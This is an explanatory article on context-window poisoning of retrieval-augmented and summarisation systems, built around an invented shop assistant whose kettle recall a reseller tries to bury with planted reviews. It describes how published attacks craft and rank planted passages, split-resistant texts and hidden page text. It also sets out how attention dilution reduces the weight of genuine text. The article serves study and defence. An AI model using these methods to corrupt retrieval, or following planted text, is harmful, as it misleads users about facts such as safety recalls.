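# Context-window poisoning in retrieval and summarisation: how attacker-controlled text marginalises genuine context

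## How outside text reaches a language model, and who can write it

A large language model can draw on its parameters, which were fixed during training, and on its context window, which is all the text available to it when it produces an answer. Companies that build products on these models fill much of that window with documents such as manuals, web pages, emails and customer reviews, some of which come from strangers. Context-window poisoning means placing text in the window so that the model makes less use of the genuine material there, without changing the model itself.

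In an invented example, a kitchenware shop has an assistant on its website. The maker of a kettle, the Alder 2, has recalled all units from March because the handle can come off when the kettle is full. The shop keeps the recall notice on file with manuals, product pages and thousands of customer reviews. A customer asks the assistant whether the Alder 2 is safe to use. A reseller with a stock of March kettles would prefer an answer that omits the recall and, like anyone else, can post reviews.

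### From a question to an answer

The shop's assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step picks passages from a document collection and places them in the model's context before the model answers. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the path from raw sources to delivered response into six stages.

Before any customer asks a question, software cuts every document into passages, or chunks. In OpenAI's hosted service, each passage is by default 800 tokens long and shares 400 tokens with the next, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Retrieval*. Most sentences in a long document therefore appear in two passages, and a sentence cut in half by one boundary usually appears whole in the neighbouring passage. The kettle's manual becomes dozens of passages, while the single-page recall notice and each review become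 one passage each.

Next, an embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. A database stores them. When the customer's question arrives, the system converts that into a vector too and looks for the closest matches. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, a study of planted passages, write the score of a passage $T_i$ for a question $Q$ as

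$$S(Q, T_i) = \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(T_i)\big)$$

Here $f_Q$ and $f_T$ are the encoders that turn the question and the passage into vectors, and Sim measures how close the two vectors are, for example by the cosine of the angle between them. Some systems use the same encoder for both.

This kind of search can find a passage that has no words in common with the question. In OpenAI's example, someone asks when we went to the moon. A sentence about the first lunar landing in July 1969 scores 0% on shared keywords and 65% on similarity of meaning, while a sentence about eating a delicious moon cake scores 40% on keywords and 28% on meaning. The search is weaker at matching exact strings. Anthropic's 2024 engineering post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* points out that an embedding model may return general material on error codes and miss the one page that has the code in question.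 Many systems therefore also run a keyword search and merge the two rankings, which helps with a name like "Alder 2".

The score above does not depend on who wrote the passage. A developer can attach attributes to a file, such as its date or region, and restrict the search to files with certain values, so the shop could in principle search its recall notices separately. Unless the shop chooses to do this, the ranking scores the text of a notice and the text of a review in the same way.

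The system then keeps the top-k, the k highest-ranked passages, and drops the rest. OpenAI returns at most 10 by default and lets developers raise that to 50. Some systems add a second round of ranking. In Anthropic's tests, the first search returned 150 passages, a reranking model scored each against the question, and the best 20 went to the answering model. Even without an attacker, this process misses relevant documents. In those tests, plain vector search left 5.7% of them out of the top 20. Adding keyword search, reranking and a short note to each passage identifying its source document reduced that to 1.9%.

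The note helped because splitting up a document can separate a passage from the words a search needs to find it. Anthropic gives the example of a passage that reports that "the company's revenue grew by 3%" without naming the company or the quarter. A recall notice could have the same problem if its second page listed the affected serial numbers but never repeated the kettle's name. Someone writing a planted passage can avoid this problem by putting the product's name and the customer's likely wording wherever they want.

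Finally, the software combines the shop's instructions to the model, the ten passages and the customer's question into one text. At the default length, the passages total up to 8,000 tokens. The model reads the combined text and writes its answer.

### Summarisers and classifiers

Many systems have no search step. In 2024 Anthropic advised developers to put their whole document collection in the prompt if it was under 200,000 tokens, or about 500 pages. Search is poorly suited to summarising, because a summary has to cover a whole document and a search returns only the parts closest to a question. OpenAI's *File Search*, the documentation for an earlier retrieval tool, describes the tool as optimised for search queries and lists better support for summarisation as a planned improvement.

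Suppose the shop also has a model that reads all of each month's reviews and notices and summarises them for staff. It also runs a marketplace, where a third model, a classifier, reads every reseller's listing and labels it "permitted" or "recalled goods". In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C gives a similar case from recruitment, in which a model scores a CV against a job's requirements and the applicant has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it. In both cases, the person with the most to gain from the model's output wrote the document it is judging.

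When there is no search step, every planted sentence reaches the model and doesn't have to rank highly first. But the attacker also can't keep the genuine text out, unless the combined text is longer than the context window and the software trims the excess. When the model receives both planted and genuine text, the attack has to change how the model uses them.

### One sequence of tokens

The model processes that text with a mechanism called attention. To produce the next token, it scores each token already in its context and uses a formula called softmax to convert the scores into shares that add up to 1. Tokens with larger shares contribute more to the next token. The model repeats this process many times in parallel and through many layers. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) write in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* that attention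 gives every token a path to every other token.

The shop's instructions, the recall notice and the reseller's reviews all reach the model in a single sequence of tokens. Programmers usually mark where each part begins and ends, but the markers are tokens too. They can affect the attention scores, but they can't prevent text in one part from influencing how the model processes another.

In a December 2025 post, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares language models with databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types a database command into an ordinary form field and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database never interprets the contents of the field as a command. David C argues that language models have no counterpart to this, because inside the model there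 is no distinction between data and instructions and "only ever 'next token'". He writes that current models do not enforce a security boundary between the two.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, concludes in its taxonomy of attacks on AI that generative models receive data and instructions through the same channel, so an attacker who controls a document can use it to affect the system that reads it.

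Developers train models to give the operator's instructions priority over anything that looks like an instruction in a document, and they mark which parts of the prompt are data. David C accepts that such methods make attacks harder, but he objects that they impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that has none, so he thinks developers may never eliminate the vulnerability completely. The shop can measure how often its assistant falls for a planted review and can reduce that rate, but it has no guarantee like the one a parameterised query gives.

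### What an attacker can write, know and not touch

A threat model starts with what the attacker can write. *CamoDocs* (Jung, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) identifies public and user-editable sources as the weak point of RAG systems. If a collection draws on Wikipedia, an attacker can edit articles, and Zou and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents. If it draws on the open web, the attacker can put up a website. An employee can add a file to a company's private collection.

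The US non-profit MITRE maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems. Its entry *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* lists any public-facing application that accepts text, including email, as a possible entry point. This clearly includes reviews and support tickets. It also includes log fields, which are easier to overlook. A visitor's browser sends a website a line of text that identifies the browser. The visitor can change that line to anything, and the server writes it into a log that a model may later summarise for the security team. Text that gets in this way can remain for a long time and affect many users.

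Researchers make different assumptions about what the attacker knows. Zou and colleagues consider two settings. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the parameters of the retriever, the component that converts text to vectors and ranks it, and can therefore compute in advance how a planted passage will score. This is realistic when the operator uses an off-the-shelf retriever, as Nvidia's ChatRTX does by default. In the black-box setting, the attacker can neither inspect nor query the retriever. *AttnTrace* (2025), a study of how to trace a bad output back to the text that caused it, assumes a far more knowledgeable attacker, who has the instruction, the full context and the language model's parameters. Few real attackers have all of these, but the assumption is useful for testing defences, because one that holds against such an attacker should hold against weaker ones.

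An attacker also needs to know where to plant the text. Public documentation may name a system's sources. If it doesn't, MITRE's *Gather RAG-Indexed Targets* notes that an attacker can question the system and watch for references to them. The attacker also doesn't know what the customer will ask. Zou and colleagues let the attacker choose the target questions beforehand, but Xu and colleagues count 31 of the 64 attack studies in their survey as aiming at a wider target, such as any future question on a topic. The reseller's case falls between these two. The reseller can't predict the customer's exact words, but customers have a limited number of ways to ask whether a kettle is safe.

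The reseller cannot alter the model's parameters, the shop's instructions or the customer's question, and cannot delete the recall notice. Zou and colleagues also assume that the attacker cannot read the collection or query the language model. The second restriction is too strict for a public assistant, since the reseller can open the shop's website and test one review after another. Attacks are still possible under both restrictions. Xu and colleagues observe that an attacker does not need to change the model or the prompt that the user sees. In 42 of their 64 attack studies, the main intervention is to corrupt the collection before any search takes place.

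### Neighbouring terms

Training-data poisoning is an older idea, in which the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from, damaging its parameters. Zou and colleagues point out that this is hard to do to a model or retriever from a company like Meta or Google. Context-window poisoning needs no access to training, and it affects only answers whose context contains the planted text. If the shop deletes the reseller's reviews, the assistant recovers without retraining, though perhaps not immediately. OpenAI warns that search results may include a removed file for a short period.

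Indirect prompt injection is harder to separate from context-window poisoning. The term covers instructions hidden in material that a model reads as data, and NIST adds that the attacker is a third party and the victim is often the system's own user. NIST lists wrong summaries and the suppression of particular sources among its effects, and these are also context-window poisoning. The two overlap, but either can occur without the other. If the reseller's review falsely claims that the maker has cleared the March kettles, it poisons the context but isn't an injection, because it contains no instruction. A hidden instruction to leave recall notices out of the answer is both. A hidden instruction to forward the customer's order history to a stranger is only an injection, because it doesn't reduce the recall notice's influence.

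Sources differ on how to separate the poisoning of a RAG collection from prompt injection. NIST classifies it under indirect prompt injection. Zou and colleagues treat the two as distinct, arguing that a prompt injection is not designed to be retrieved and that a detector can spot an instruction fairly easily. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning* covers both false information and malicious instructions. The distinction matters to defenders because a filter that looks for commands will miss a plain false statement.

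"Context poisoning" on its own is looser still. Ghaffari and colleagues use it without an attacker, for the fall in accuracy when someone adds irrelevant or confusable text that leaves the correct answer unchanged. Elastic, which sells search software, lists five causes in *How to defend your RAG system from context poisoning*. Only one is malicious text, and the others include outdated pages and contradictory sources. *Confused ChatGPT* (2026) uses the phrase more narrowly, for cases where one app connected to ChatGPT contaminates a shared session and the effect surfaces later through a different app. Studies without an attacker are still relevant to the reseller's case, since a reseller can supply irrelevant or confusable text on purpose, but the studies' figures don't show how much worse things get when someone picks that text to do harm.

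### Four ways for genuine text to lose influence

The shop has the recall notice, and the notice is correct. The customer can still come away without hearing of the recall, and there are four routes to that result:

1. The search never retrieves the notice. The reseller posts enough reviews that closely match the question to take all ten places, and the notice ranks eleventh.
2. The notice is in the context but loses attention. Nine long passages about kettles, handles and safety surround it, the share of attention that falls on it shrinks, and the answer passes over it.
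3. The model reads the notice and disbelieves it. Several reviews claim that the maker has since inspected the March kettles and found nothing wrong, and the model sides with the reviews.
4. The model follows an instruction to disregard the notice. One review contains text that poses as a message from the shop and declares recall notices out of date.

A single planted review can work by more than one of these routes. A customer who reads only that the kettle is fine cannot tell which, but the shop needs to know because fixing one route may make another more effective. For example, raising k from 10 to 50 would bring an eleventh-ranked recall notice back into the context, but it would also add 39 other passages that compete with it for attention.

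## How planted passages take the place of genuine ones in retrieval

The search step passes on a fixed number of passages, so every planted passage that gets in keeps another one out. If m planted passages outrank every genuine passage and the system keeps the top k, the number of genuine passages left is at most

$$\max(0,\; k-m)$$

Five planted passages fill the whole context when k = 5. When k = 10, they leave room for at most five genuine passages, and often fewer, because text that doesn't answer the question takes some of the remaining places.

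A genuine passage at rank r before the attack drops to rank r + m, and it stays in the context only if r + m is no larger than k. Suppose the recall notice for the Alder 2 ranks third for the customer's question. Five planted reviews that outrank it push it down to eighth, which removes it at k = 5 but not at k = 10. The reseller needs eight such reviews to remove it at k = 10, and 48 at k = 50.

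These are counts of passages, and one document can supply several. OpenAI's default settings start a new 800-token passage every 400 tokens, so a planted web page of 2,400 tokens becomes five passages. All five would still have to match the question better than the notice does.

### PoisonedRAG

Zou and colleagues were the first to build an attack on this basis. Their attacker picks M target questions and a false target answer R for each one, then adds N planted passages per question to the collection. Writing D for the original collection and Γ for all the planted passages together, the attacker's problem is

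$$\max_{\Gamma}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbb{I}\Big(\mathrm{LLM}\big(Q_i;\,\mathcal{E}(Q_i;\,\mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)\big)=R_i\Big)$$

This expression is the attack success rate. $\mathcal{E}(Q_i; \mathcal{D}\cup\Gamma)$ is the top-k passages that the search returns from the poisoned collection, LLM(·) is the model's answer, and the indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 if that answer matches the target and 0 otherwise.

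An attacker without the model's parameters can't solve this directly, so Zou and colleagues derive two conditions that each planted passage should meet. The retrieval condition is that the passage ranks in the top k for the target question. The generation condition is that the model gives the target answer when the passage is its only context. The researchers reason that a passage that works alone is more likely to work alongside others.

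The conditions can conflict. A passage identical to the question would rank very high but assert nothing. Zou and colleagues therefore join two pieces of text, a search part s and a content part c. The content part is a false statement of about 30 words. They have a language model write it, test whether it produces the target answer by itself, and try again if it doesn't, which takes between one and three attempts on average. In the black-box setting the search part is simply the target question, since no text resembles a question more than the question itself. In the white-box setting the attacker can adjust the search part to raise the score:

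$$s = \arg\max_{s'}\; \mathrm{Sim}\big(f_Q(Q),\, f_T(s'\oplus c)\big)$$

The symbol ⊕ means that one text follows the other.

Zou and colleagues tested the attack on three collections of 2.7, 5.2 and 8.8 million passages. They used 100 short factual questions for each collection and planted five passages per question. The system kept the top five passages, and Google's PaLM 2 wrote the answers. In the black-box setting, the attack succeeded on 97% of questions from Natural Questions (NQ), a set of real search queries; 99% from HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several articles; and 91% from MS MARCO, a set built from Bing searches. With seven other answering models, the black-box success rate never fell below 88%.

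On NQ, both parts of the passage were necessary. The search part alone filled the context but produced the target answer only 3% of the time. The content part alone produced it 69% of the time, because the search retrieved only about half of those passages. On HotpotQA, the content part alone succeeded every time, so a false statement on the right topic can rank highly without the search part. In the black-box setting, planted passages appeared in the results for only 0.3% of 1,000 non-target questions, so an operator who spot-checks the system with ordinary questions would probably not notice the attack.

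### How much of the 90% comes from missing passages

For each question, Zou and colleagues planted as many passages as the system retrieved. In the black-box tests, planted passages made up 96% of those retrieved on NQ, 100% on HotpotQA and 89% on MS MARCO. On NQ that leaves, on average, one other passage for every five questions. The headline rates were therefore measured when the model had almost nothing but planted text to read, so they aren't evidence that a model prefers a planted passage to a genuine one.

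Another of their experiments comes closer to showing this. They kept k at five and varied how many of the five passages were planted. The success rates in the black-box setting were:

| Planted passages | Other passages | NQ | HotpotQA | MS MARCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 3 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 1 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 0 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

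The attack worked about half as often when one of the five passages was planted as when all five were. So the absence of genuine text could account for up to half of the headline success rate. The share can't be determined more exactly from this experiment, because each extra planted passage both removes another passage and repeats the false claim.

Even the 48% may overstate what one planted passage can do against genuine text. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, counted how many of the top five passages contain the correct answer when nobody attacks the system. For most NQ questions, only one did. Some of the "other" passages in the table therefore probably don't help the model.

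Raising k helps bring genuine passages back only when there are some further down the ranking. Zou and colleagues kept five planted passages and raised k to 50, so that planted text made up about a tenth of the context. On HotpotQA, the attack still succeeded 41% of the time in the black-box setting, and planting more passages raised the rate again. Zhang and colleagues found that on NQ most attacks worked about equally well whatever the value of k. They explain that NQ has few correct passages for each question, so the extra places mostly went to irrelevant text. The shop has only one recall notice, so raising k would not retrieve a second one to support it.

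### The same attacks under one set of conditions

Zhang and colleagues ran 13 published attacks in a single setting, with k = 5, 100 target questions for each type of attack and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the answering model. Black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of NQ questions, down from the original 97%, even though the search retrieved the planted passages as reliably as before. The model answered 27% of the questions correctly. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the change of answering model. Filling the context is evidently not always enough, perhaps because a model can sometimes answer from what it learned in training. In the same test, planted passages that told the model to give the target answer succeeded 94% of the time.

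Some attacks did much worse than their inventors had reported. Phantom, which is meant to make a system refuse any question containing a chosen word, never worked on NQ, and a similar attack called BadRAG worked 35% of the time. Published success rates evidently depend heavily on the original set-up.

Zhang and colleagues then added more passages containing the correct answers to each collection. On NQ, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 62% to 11% with a medium expansion and to 3% with a large one. Correct passages now outranked many of the planted ones, whose retrieval score, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped from 0.96 to 0.48 and then to 0.19. CorruptRAG, an attack that tries to get the most out of each planted passage, was less affected. One version still succeeded on 50% of the questions after the medium expansion and 20% after the large one. This suggests that the shop would be safer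 if it put its recall information in several differently worded documents instead of a single notice.

More elaborate RAG designs gave only limited protection. Zou and colleagues tested their attack on Self-RAG and CRAG, which check whether retrieved text is relevant, and it still succeeded 70% to 87% of the time. Planted passages are written to be relevant, so a relevance check is unlikely to reject them. Zhang and colleagues tested six other designs and found that passages written for a plain RAG system worked against many of them.

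The exception was FLARE, which skips retrieval when the model doesn't need it. Planted passages can't affect an answer given without a search, but this protects only questions the model can answer from its training. A model trained before the March recall has to look it up, and that search can return the planted reviews.

### Split passages and reworded questions

In the PoisonedRAG tests, each planted text entered the collection whole, and the user typed the exact question the attacker had prepared for. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Confundo* that neither condition is realistic. A passage boundary can fall inside the planted text and separate the words that get it retrieved from the words that mislead the model.

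With passages of 128 tokens and no overlap, a boundary would split a 40-token planted text about 30% of the time. In Hu and colleagues' tests, an earlier attack, AuthChain, produced texts of about 115 words, or roughly 140 tokens, which is longer than a whole passage, so a boundary would always split them. Overlap prevents this: if each passage shares 400 tokens with the next, any planted text shorter than 400 tokens appears whole in at least one passage. The shop may have chosen overlapping passages to avoid cutting a warning in half, but the same setting keeps the reseller's text intact.

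Hu and colleagues trained a small language model to write planted texts that work under these conditions. They rewarded texts that ranked highly in three different retrievers, misled a stand-in answering model, still worked when the question was reworded, and read fluently. They also cut each text at a random point, scored the two pieces separately and kept the better score. The model learned to write texts in which either piece could work on its own.

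The tests of Confundo used 128-token passages, three retrieved passages per question (k = 3) and one planted text of at most 40 tokens per question. The attacker knew nothing about the target system and couldn't query it. Success ranged from 86% to 92% across answering models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. When Llama 3 8B answered questions about the Harry Potter books, Confundo succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 54% for AuthChain, the best of the earlier attacks. Rewording the questions reduced Confundo's success rate by 7% and those of the earlier attacks by 40 to 50%.

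Displacement can't account for most of this. A single planted text usually takes one of the three retrieval slots, leaving two for other passages, and Hu and colleagues had chosen their settings to make the system as accurate as possible without an attack. The planted text seems to have influenced the output more than the other material in the model's context.

In tests by Zou and colleagues, rewording the question reduced the attack's success rate by less, from 97% to 87% on NQ and from 91% to 79% on MS MARCO. One likely reason is that they planted five passages per question, so the attack could still succeed if some of them failed. Chatbots may also reword questions themselves. Zhang and colleagues built one that rewrites each question using the earlier dialogue before it searches, and the attacks became less effective.

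### When the attacker doesn't know the question

In both PoisonedRAG and Confundo, the attacker writes a text for a particular question, though Confundo tolerates changes in the question's wording. *Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* criticises this approach because an attacker who depends on a particular query would have to watch a conversation, write a passage and insert it before the system answers. An operator could prevent that by temporarily freezing the collection. In the DirtyRAG attack, the attacker instead generates passages without knowing the query or the system's internals, and can choose what message they carry.

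The criticism is fair for questions that nobody could predict, but it applies less to the reseller, who can easily guess the target question and post reviews months ahead. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works without knowing the query or having access to the system's internals. According to Xu and colleagues, the attack simulates users with different personas to approximate what real users will ask.

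Instead of pushing planted documents up the ranking, an attacker may be able to push a genuine one down. *Someone Hid It* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies small insertions that raise or lower a document's rank, again when the attacker doesn't know the query. An attacker needs edit access to a genuine document to lower its rank this way. The reseller can't edit the recall notice, but anyone might be able to edit a page carrying a warning on a public wiki.

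Defences haven't kept up with attacks of this wider kind, which only 2 of the 56 defence studies in Xu and colleagues' survey address.

### Passages that mix genuine and planted text

Planted and genuine text can also appear in the same passage. Suppose the shop stores each product page as one document, with the recall notice at the top and customer reviews below. A passage of 800 tokens could then contain the whole notice and the reseller's review. Any search that retrieves the notice also retrieves the review, even if the review would rank low on its own. A filter that keeps or drops whole passages can't remove the review without removing the notice too.

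Hu and colleagues tried something close to this on the homepage of an invented person. They put planted text in the page's source code, where visitors couldn't see it but scraping software would pick it up. A RAG system could correctly answer 40 questions about the person before the change, but only two of them afterwards. Hu and colleagues present this as a way for site owners to prevent unauthorised use of their pages, but it also shows that planted text can spoil the genuine text around it without displacing any of it. The effect weakens somewhat as passages get longer. A 40-token text makes up almost a third of a 128-token passage but only a twentieth of an 800-token one, and Confundo's success rate fell slightly as Hu and colleagues increased the passage size.

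### Truncation

A system can also lose genuine text when a passage is longer than the embedding model accepts. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (Chang, Bao and colleagues) notes that one version of Contriever, a widely used embedding model, accepts at most 512 tokens. If a developer gives it 800-token passages and the software cuts off the excess, the last 288 tokens of each passage have no effect on the ranking, so a warning there can't help the passage match a question about it. Someone who can add text at the top of a shared page can push a warning into the part that gets cut off without deleting it from the page.

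The context window has a limit too, which matters most for systems without a search step. If the window holds W tokens and the software keeps all A tokens of planted text, at most W − A tokens remain for everything else. Suppose the shop's summariser has room for 200,000 tokens and a normal month brings 150,000 tokens of reviews and notices. The reseller can fill the remaining space with 250 reviews of 200 tokens each. Each further review then forces out an equal amount of other text. If the software drops the oldest text first, a recall notice from the first day of the month will be among the first items removed.

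The experiments described above all concern search, so only this arithmetic supports the claim about the summariser. The shop can avoid the problem by summarising the month in batches or by reserving space for its own notices. Posting hundreds of reviews is also much more conspicuous than posting five.

### Do the attacks assume too much?

One objection to this research is that it assumes the attacker has write access. Zou and colleagues reply that the attack needs only a few hundred tokens per question, so a handful of Wikipedia edits would be enough. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) adds that systems which cite their sources show an attacker where to write, and reports that an attack based on those citations was feasible against RAG systems in real use. *The Silent Saboteur* (2025) describes an attack that modifies an existing document to move it into the top k, so the attacker doesn't always have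 to add a new one.

These replies are convincing for open collections but much less so for closed ones. If the shop's assistant searched only manuals and notices written by staff, the reseller would need an accomplice inside the company. Once the assistant also searches customer reviews, we no longer have to assume that the reseller has write access, because the shop gives it to everyone.

Getting text into a collection doesn't guarantee that a search will find it. Chang and colleagues planted hidden instructions in 11 standard collections and searched them with natural questions, retrieving the top five results each time (k = 5). The search never retrieved the instructions. When the researchers put a short optimised string of tokens in front of each instruction, retrieval rose to nearly 100% across eight embedding models. The attacker needed one planted item and the ability to send text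 to the embedding model and read back its vectors. With OpenAI's embedding models, the attack cost as little as $0.21 per target question.

Chang and colleagues also report that repeating the user's question in the planted text barely helps, although the same technique gave PoisonedRAG most of the places in the context. This is probably because PoisonedRAG's false statements are about the same topic as the question, while an instruction to run a program is not, and its unrelated words move the text's vector away from the question's. The reseller's reviews are already about kettles and safety, so they are closer to the PoisonedRAG case.

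The other common objection is that most experiments use short factual questions. Zou and colleagues chose such questions because a program can easily check whether an answer contains a given name or date. They also tried a task in which the system judges whether retrieved text supports or refutes a claim, and the black-box attack succeeded 97% of the time. When an agent wrote its own searches over several steps, the success rate fell to between 52% and 72%.

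Hu and colleagues went beyond short answers and tried to make responses about controversial topics negative. With Qwen3 8B as the answering model, the share of responses that a sentiment classifier rated negative rose from 6% to 60%, while two earlier attacks designed for this purpose reached at most 10%. In another test, they specified the correct answer as one the system should avoid. With Llama 3 8B, the share of responses that omitted it and that a detector judged unsupported rose from 2% to 95%.

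That last test is the closest to what the reseller wants, an answer that omits the recall, but the match is imperfect. In the example that Hu and colleagues print, someone asks how to fold a quilt and gets an unrelated response. A customer who asked about a kettle and got an answer like that would probably ask again. The reseller needs a sensible, reassuring answer that leaves out one fact, and a high rate of obviously wrong responses is weak evidence that planted text can produce that kind of answer.

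## How attention is divided between genuine and competing text

Even if the recall notice reaches the model along with nine other passages, it may have little effect on the answer. The shares of attention add up to 1, so more attention to the other passages leaves less for the notice.

### The softmax formula

To score the tokens in its context, the model uses a query vector $q$ for its current position and a key vector $k_j$ for each earlier token $j$. It computes both with matrices that it learned in training. How well the two match is the token's attention score, or logit:

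$$s_j = \frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in each vector. The search step made a similar comparison between a question and a whole passage. The model makes its comparison for every token, in many parallel units called attention heads, which can weight text differently. Meta's Llama-3-8B has 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so it computes 1,024 sets of scores for every token it writes.

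To keep the arithmetic simple, treat each passage as a single token for now. If the genuine passage has the score $s^*$, softmax gives it this share of a head's attention, or attention mass:

$$a^* = \frac{e^{s^*}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

An attention head computes each token's share of attention by dividing its exponentiated score by the sum of the exponentiated scores for all tokens in the context, including those in the genuine passage. The head then averages the vectors that carry each token's content, using the shares as weights. If the shares of a passage's tokens add up to 0.2, the passage supplies a fifth of the weight and other text supplies the rest.

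Dividing the top and bottom by $e^{s^*}$ gives a more useful form:

$$a^* = \frac{1}{1+\sum_{j\neq *} e^{-\Delta_j}},\qquad \Delta_j = s^*-s_j$$

$\Delta_j$ is the genuine passage's margin over competitor $j$. Each competitor adds a positive term to the denominator, so if the scores stay the same, adding text reduces the genuine passage's share, an effect called attention dilution. Even a toaster review takes a little attention from the recall notice, because softmax gives every token a positive share. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) analyses an alternative to softmax that can give tokens a share of exactly zero. It could exclude the toaster review, but probably not a review that scores almost as high as the notice.

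### Why similar text takes so much more

A competitor's term, $e^{-\Delta}$, shrinks exponentially as the margin $\Delta$ grows. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) illustrate this in *The First Drop of Ink* with a genuine passage that scores 9 and two kinds of distractors, which are passages that don't answer the question. Hard distractors, which resemble the genuine passage, score 8, and easy ones, which don't, score 1. For the shop, a review that discusses the Alder 2's handle would be a hard distractor, and a review of a toaster would be an easy one.

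With 100 easy distractors, the genuine share is 8,103 / (8,103 + 272), or 0.97, since $e^9$ is about 8,103 and $e^1$ is about 2.7. Swapping one easy distractor for a hard one adds $e^8$, about 2,981, to the denominator and brings the share down to 0.71. Further swaps give:

| Hard distractors | Easy distractors | Genuine share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.97 |
| 1 | 99 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 95 | 0.35 |
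| 10 | 90 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 50 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.03 |

The genuine passage has the highest score in every row, but the distractors' combined weight reduces its share of attention.

In this example, one hard distractor receives as much attention as $e^7$, or about 1,100, easy ones. Pushing the genuine share below one half takes three hard distractors or almost 3,000 easy ones. A reseller who wants to dilute the recall notice therefore gains very little from posting long reviews with no particular topic.

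Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, prove a general version. If at least $m$ competitors score within $\Delta$ of the genuine passage, then

$$a^* \le \frac{1}{1+m\,e^{-\Delta}}$$

For ten competitors within a margin of 1, the limit is 0.214. The exact share in the table is 0.212, so the 90 easy distractors make almost no difference.

### Why the share falls steeply and then flattens

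Gao and colleagues kept the length of the context fixed and varied the proportion $p$ of the distractor text that was hard. They write the genuine share as

$$\alpha(p) = \frac{1}{1+(1-p)\,a+p\,b+c}$$

with

$$a=T_d\,e^{-\Delta_e},\qquad b=T_d\,e^{-\Delta_h},\qquad c=T_o\,e^{-\Delta_o}$$

$T_d$ is the number of distractor tokens, and $\Delta_e$ and $\Delta_h$ are the genuine passage's average margins over easy and hard distractors. The last term, $c$, covers other tokens such as the question and the operator's instructions. In the worked example, $T_d$ is 100 and $c$ is zero, so $a$ is about 0.03 and $b$ is about 37.

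Writing $D(p)$ for the denominator, the slope of the curve and the rate at which the slope changes are

$$\alpha'(p) = -\frac{b-a}{D(p)^2},\qquad \alpha''(p) = \frac{2(b-a)^2}{D(p)^3}$$

The slope is always negative because $b$ is larger than $a$, so more hard text always reduces attention to the genuine passage. The second expression is always positive, so the curve is convex and falls fastest at the start. In the worked example, the slope is about −34 when no distractors are hard, −1.7 when a tenth are, and −0.03 when all are.

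Each swap adds about 0.37 to the denominator, which is an increase of more than a third when the denominator is 1.03 but only 1% when it is 37. Once hard distractors make up most of the denominator, an attacker has to double the number of them to halve the genuine share again.

The same curve suggests that a context is hard to clean up. Removing five of ten hard distractors raises the genuine share only from 0.21 to 0.35, and removing nine raises it only to 0.71. Gao and colleagues found a similar pattern in the accuracy of several models. For most of them, the first tenth of hard text caused a disproportionate share of the loss.

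Gao and colleagues' derivation has a flaw that affects the level of the curve. A genuine passage of $T_g$ tokens should contribute $T_g$ to both the top and the bottom of the fraction, but they replace it with 1 both times, reasoning that the passage is short compared with the distractors. Keeping $T_g$ is equivalent to dividing $a$, $b$ and $c$ by $T_g$. The curve still falls and is still convex, but the share can be many times larger, as the next calculation illustrates.

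### Margins measured in Llama 3.1

The scores of 9, 8 and 1 are illustrative. To find the margins in a real model, Gao and colleagues measured attention scores inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their hard distractors were Wikipedia passages that a keyword search returned for the question but that didn't contain the answer. The easy ones repeated a few sentences about the colour of the grass, the sky and the sun.

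The researchers looked only at the attention heads that specialise in finding relevant passages, about 1% to 2% of the total. For each setting, they used 50 questions to identify these heads and another 150 to measure the margins. The margin was about 7 to 10 over easy distractors and about 2 to 3 over hard ones, and the two margins differed by 5.83 on average. A token of hard text therefore receives roughly $e^{5.83}$, or 340, times as much attention as a token of easy text. When a tenth of the distractor text is hard, that tenth receives about 97% of the attention given to distractors.

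The gap shrank from 8.0 when 1% of the distractors were hard to 4.1 when 90% were, so the ratio fell from almost 3,000 to about 60. Gao and colleagues point out that this makes the start of the curve even steeper, because the first hard distractors have the greatest advantage over the easy text they replace. The formula is an approximation because it treats the margins as fixed, but they change with the surrounding text.

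These measurements allow a rough estimate of the genuine text's share of attention in a long context. The estimate assumes a genuine passage of 125 tokens among 1,000 distractors of the same length, with margins of 8.5 over easy text and 2.5 over hard text, and ignores everything else in the context. The genuine share is about 0.83 when all the distractors are easy, 0.49 when 1% are hard, 0.11 when 10% are hard and 0.01 when all are hard. Without the correction for the passage's length, the formula would give 0.04 instead of 0.83 when all the distractors are easy.

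The shop's assistant is better placed because it reads only ten passages. If the other nine were all hard distractors with margins of 2 to 3, the recall notice would receive between 45% and 69% of the attention that these heads give to the passages. With 50 passages, it would receive between 13% and 29%. Ordinary text on a similar subject may therefore not be enough to bury a notice in a short context, but raising k makes the notice easier to bury.

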